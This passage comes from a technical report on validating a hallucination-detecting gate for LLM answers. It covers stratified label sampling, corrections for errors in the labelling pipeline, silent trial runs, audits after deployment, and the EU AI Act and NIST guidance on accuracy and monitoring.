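The estimated recall is 210/300, or 70%. Without reweighting it would be 70/95, or 74%, and if the team ignored the lowest group it would be 78%. This design needs about 2,210 labels for a margin of error just under 10 points, while random sampling would need nearly 2,900. The lowest group matters most after a shift because it contains the errors that the monitor confidently misses.

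In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested this method on a filter for toxic comments. They scored comments with a separate classifier and simulated the labelling on a dataset with known labels. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. They recommend using groups of equal size and labelling a small pilot sample from each to find out where more labels would help most. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as people provide the final labels.

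Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favour suspicious examples within each group, then reweight to compensate. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. But the gains varied widely, and on one dataset it worked better to favour suspicious examples without grouping them first.

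These methods depend on the score still being informative. If the monitor gives a hallucination a very low score after the shift, the team might sample it at one-fiftieth of the usual rate, and finding it would add 50 errors to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but a single label can change it a lot. Setting a minimum sampling rate for every answer limits this problem.

### When the labels are wrong

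More labels don't help if the labelling procedure itself makes systematic mistakes. The pipeline that Obeso and colleagues used caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities. Call these rates S and E. If r is the true hallucination rate, the rate that the labels show is:

observed rate = S × r + E × (1 − r)

The table shows what this pipeline would report about a monitor with a true recall of 70% and a true false-positive rate of 10%, assuming the monitor's errors are unrelated to the pipeline's.

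| True hallucination rate | Rate according to the labels | Measured recall | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 51% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% | 32% | 11% |
| 3% | 18% | 18% | 10% |

Labeling errors lower measured recall most when hallucinations are rare. At a 3% hallucination rate, the pipeline would label 177 of every 1,000 entities as hallucinated, and 153 of those labels would be wrong. Scored against these labels, the monitor would seem to miss most hallucinations.

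A monitor can also look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. This may have inflated the measured performance of Obeso and colleagues' probes.

If a team knows S and E, it can correct the rate by rearranging the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

r = (observed rate − E) / (S − E)

To correct recall, the team can apply this separately to flagged and unflagged outputs. But small errors in E have large effects. At a 10% hallucination rate, if the pipeline wrongly flags 17% of correct entities instead of 15.8%, the corrected recall is 61% instead of 70%. Measuring E on 1,000 correct entities would still leave a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, enough to cause this mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected estimate.

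*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when S − E is small. It also considers a method that starts from human labels on a small sample and adjusts the result using automatic labels on a larger one:

estimate = human rate + λ × (automatic rate on the large sample − automatic rate on the small sample)

λ controls how much weight the automatic labels get, and when it is 0, the estimate uses only human labels. If the monitor will withhold answers, the human sample should include both answers it passed and answers it flagged, because the automatic labeller may be more accurate on one group than the other.

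### Running the gate silently

In a silent run, the monitor scores live answers and records what the gate would have done, but users see every answer. This can reveal faults that saved test data would miss. When Kwong and colleagues' model collapsed, the main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting them raised AUROC to 0.85. The team had first blamed younger patients and a change in which kidney was obstructed, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.51.

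However, the repaired model flagged 68% of the unobstructed kidneys at a threshold chosen on earlier data, compared with 31% in development. Fixing the files had restored most of the model's ability to rank obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones, but not the intended false alarm rate. After retraining on data from the first silent trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial and flagged 46% of unobstructed kidneys. A hallucination monitor could have a similarly simple fault, such as reading the wrong token after the prompt template changes.

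Silent runs complement offline tests. In an experiment on upgrades to AI systems that control robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that tests in isolation caught 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and silent runs caught the other 40%. The split depends on the faults in that experiment, but one type of fault, instability when the system retried an action, appeared only under live timing.

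Wu's experience suggests checking that a detector's verdicts take effect, as well as that they are correct. On its first live run, the detector wrongly flagged star ratings that several sources repeated for legitimate reasons. Before activation, Wu discovered that the program never loaded the file containing the on-off setting, so the detector would have stayed off. On the day of activation, reports listed its verdicts as affecting the scores, but the system added them too late to change any score. A team can look for faults like the last two by planting a known hallucination in a test conversation and checking that the gate withholds it.

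Wu also set the conditions for activation before reading the results of the silent run, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards. One condition required either a confirmed catch or a period without alarms. This is too weak to justify activation, because a broken detector that never raises an alarm would meet it. A better condition would set a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate, both measured on labelled answers that include some the monitor did not flag.

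There is no standard length for a silent run. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials of medical AI vary widely and lack formal guidance. The number of labels needed is a more useful guide than a fixed number of days. A service that can label 100 random answers a day would need 27 days to reach 2,700 labels.

Even a long silent run can't show how people respond to a gate. Users might rephrase a question until the gate lets an answer through, or turn to a less reliable source. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running predictive models in hospital record systems, stresses that the final test of a model is how its use affects outcomes. A team could activate the gate for a small random share of users and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such limited rollouts, with stopping conditions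 set in advance.

### Audits and new validation

Once the monitor starts withholding answers, the operator needs to audit random samples of both withheld and released answers. Detecting a large failure takes fewer labels than measuring recall precisely. If recall fell from 70% to 50%, an audit with about 35 hallucinated answers would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Finding that many would require labelling about 120 random answers at a 30% hallucination rate, or nearly 1,200 at 3%. A service with rare hallucinations could spread the labelling over several weeks, but a failed monitor might then go undetected for that long.

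Some events call for new validation before the next scheduled audit. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* names new model releases, revised prompts and changes in the document collection. For an internal monitor, the list should also include fine-tuning, a change in numeric precision, and any change to the layer or tokens that the probe reads. New subjects, languages or answer lengths should also prompt validation, as should a drift alarm or an unexplained change in the alarm rate.

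How much validation the monitor needs can depend on what changed. After a change in numeric precision, rescoring stored answers may be enough, but after fine-tuning the team needs new answers and labels. Until those labels are ready, the monitor can annotate or reroute answers instead of withholding them.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" for their intended purpose and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include, for example, those used to screen job applicants or built into certain medical devices. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, to collect and analyse performance data after release under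 a documented plan.

An ordinary chatbot isn't usually high-risk, so these articles wouldn't apply to its monitor. They would apply to a monitor inside a high-risk system, as part of that system. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

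Neither article sets a minimum recall, a maximum false-positive rate or a number of answers to label. Article 15 doesn't define accuracy either, as Wei and colleagues point out. They study a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report the accuracy of automated moderation, and argue that platforms should report precision and recall. Their toxic-comment filter, for example, was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. Accuracy would be similarly misleading for a hallucination gate. At a 3% hallucination rate, a gate that never withholds anything makes the right decision on 97% of answers, while the monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate does so on only 89%.

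The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment, document how far the results generalise, and monitor systems in production. A companion profile from 2024 lists confabulation, its term for hallucination, among the risks of generative AI. NIST leaves the metrics, acceptable error rates and amount of testing to each organisation.
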